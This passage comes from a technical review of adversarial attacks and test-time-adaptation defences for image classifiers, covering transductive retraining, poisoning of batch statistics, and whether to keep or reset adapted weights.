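The gain comes from the attacker not having seen the new network, which doesn't seem to learn anything from the test images. ATRM, another defence by Chen and colleagues, does learn from the test batch, by matching the features of adversarial training examples to those of the test images. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 94.3% on MNIST and 53.5% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as without the matching. The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 networks differed, but it suggests that most of ATRM's benefit also comes from the attacker not having seen the network.

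Keeping the new network secret takes a lot of compute, since every CIFAR-10 batch requires 110 passes through the training data with ten-step PGD. The secrecy lasts only until an attacker obtains the network or can copy it through queries. DANN also trains from scratch with private randomness, and that isn't enough to protect it.

An attacker has much less to guess about deep CAMA's finetuning, which starts from weights the attacker is assumed to know and is random mainly in its sampling of latent codes and batches. The attacker's simulated updates should therefore be close to the defender's real one, which makes GMSA a suitable test of deep CAMA. The attack is also computationally feasible, because each simulated update changes only the networks attached to M.

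Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which transduction helps. It has two normally distributed classes and too little training data for any fixed classifier to do much better than guessing under attack. The transductive learner receives one attacked point and builds two linear classifiers, one that labels the point +1 with a wide margin and one that labels it −1. It keeps whichever makes fewer errors on held-out training data, and Chen and colleagues prove that this choice is rarely wrong.

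However, the proof assumes that the attacked point is independent of the held-out data, even though the attacker in the paper's threat model has seen all of that data. The result appears to depend on this independence. Without private randomness, a defence that updates on a single input and then labels it is still a fixed rule from inputs to labels, as with the concentric spheres, so the lower bound for fixed classifiers should apply. The theorem is therefore better evidence for keeping some data secret than for retraining.

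### When only some of the batch is attacked

Deep CAMA's attack tests never mixed attacked and clean images, and the two-feature example from the CIFAR-binary discussion shows why this could matter. There the defender refits a variance $s^2$ to discount the fragile feature. If a fraction $p$ of the batch is attacked and the defender knows the labels, the best value is $p\epsilon^2$. At ε = 0.5, accuracy on the attacked inputs is then:

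| Share of batch attacked | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| none refitted ($s^2 = 0$) | 14% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 19% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 92% |

A lone attacker gets almost the same result as if there were no finetuning. Deep CAMA infers a separate m for each image, so it might handle mixtures better than this model, but its networks still have to learn the attack from a small share of the gradient. The finding that 1% of the data is enough to learn a vertical shift doesn't show that they can, because every image in that 1% was shifted.

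Finetuning on each image separately would stop images from affecting one another, but the defence could no longer use evidence from the rest of the batch. In the same example, refitting to the batch corrected a confident wrong label that refitting to a single input could leave in place.

DENT's accuracy also depends on the mix of classes in each batch. The method has a term that encourages varied predictions within a batch. Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 images and submit them sorted by label, so that each batch contained only some of the classes. The perturbations were no larger than before, but DENT's accuracy with its best network fell from 59.3% to 50.3%, well below the 58.0% that the same network reached without adaptation.

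### Poisoning other people's images

A poisoning attacker submits images that make the model mislabel someone else's unaltered image, whereas the attacks described so far make it mislabel the attacked images themselves. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning on six methods that adapt to distribution shifts such as noise or snow. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200 ImageNet photographs, the model gave a chosen victim image the attacker's chosen label in at least 92.8% of trials for every method. On CIFAR-10, ten malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%.

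The attacker could see the rest of the batch and put anything in the malicious images. Even when changes to those images were limited to 8/255, an attack with 32 of them succeeded almost every time on ImageNet.

Most of the damage came through batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance. Many adaptation methods recompute these from the test batch. If $m$ out of $n$ values move by $L$, the mean moves by $mL/n$, so an attacker can move it any distance with one extreme value. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median, which stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half are malicious. It still computes the variance by averaging squared distances from the median, because a more robust measure reduced accuracy too much. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover the variance, which a single extreme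 value can still distort. The method nevertheless did better than earlier defences in the paper's experiments.

Filtering out images with uncertain predictions helped less. When malicious images made up 20% of a batch, they still made up at least 15% of what remained after filtering. The attack tends to produce images that the network labels confidently.

These results apply to deep CAMA only by analogy, because its finetuning, as described, passes information between images through the weights, and Wu and colleagues mostly ignored weight updates when they designed their attack. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides closer evidence. Its attacker cannot see other users' images or the current weights. Instead, the attacker copies the public base model, keeps updating the copy to match the answers to their own queries, and uses PGD on it to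 make the poisoned images. An extra penalty keeps the internal features of these images similar to those of clean ones, so that damage to the attacker's images carries over to other users' images.

Su and colleagues measured the error rate on other users' corrupted CIFAR-10 images under two attacks. One makes the network confident in wrong labels, and the other makes it spread its prediction evenly over all the wrong labels. The safeguards in the table are cumulative.

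| Update rule | Confident attack | Spread-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Make predictions more confident (Tent) | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| + skip uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| + require agreement between altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| + average the weights slowly over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Without poisoning, Tent's error rate was 19.7%. Poisoning made plain Tent worse than not adapting at all, while the full set of safeguards removed nearly all the damage. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the danger by giving attackers too much access. Their conclusion seems right for the better methods, but not for simple ones.

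Adopting all these safeguards would make Deep CAMA less able to adapt to new attacks. Excluding images that look uncertain or unlikely may remove the attacked ones it needs to learn from, and weights that change too slowly for an attacker to corrupt will also be slow to learn a new manipulation. Deep CAMA already has two protections, its frozen networks and the clean labelled data in its objective, but nobody seems to have tested either against deliberate poisoning.

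### Keeping or resetting the updated model

Resetting the weights after each batch confines any harm to that batch. In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li instead recommend that a robust model adapt continuously as manipulations change. This means keeping the updated weights, so the effects of poisoned inputs can build up across batches. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports significant damage from a low share of poisoned inputs spread evenly through a stream.

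Attacks on RMC show that adapting to one input at a time does not protect a classifier if the defender keeps the adapted weights. Chen and colleagues sent RMC 100 attacked images, then attacked the resulting model. When RMC used an adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell to 0.1% on MNIST and 16.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.8% and 39.6% when the attacker had to guess the current weights. An extended version of RMC, which refreshes its stored adversarial examples as the network changes, retained accuracies of 4.0% and 23.5%.

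Finetuning Deep CAMA on attacked digits did not change its accuracy on clean ones, which is encouraging for a defender who wants to keep the finetuned weights. But the attacks were designed to fool the model before finetuning, not to damage the finetuned model.
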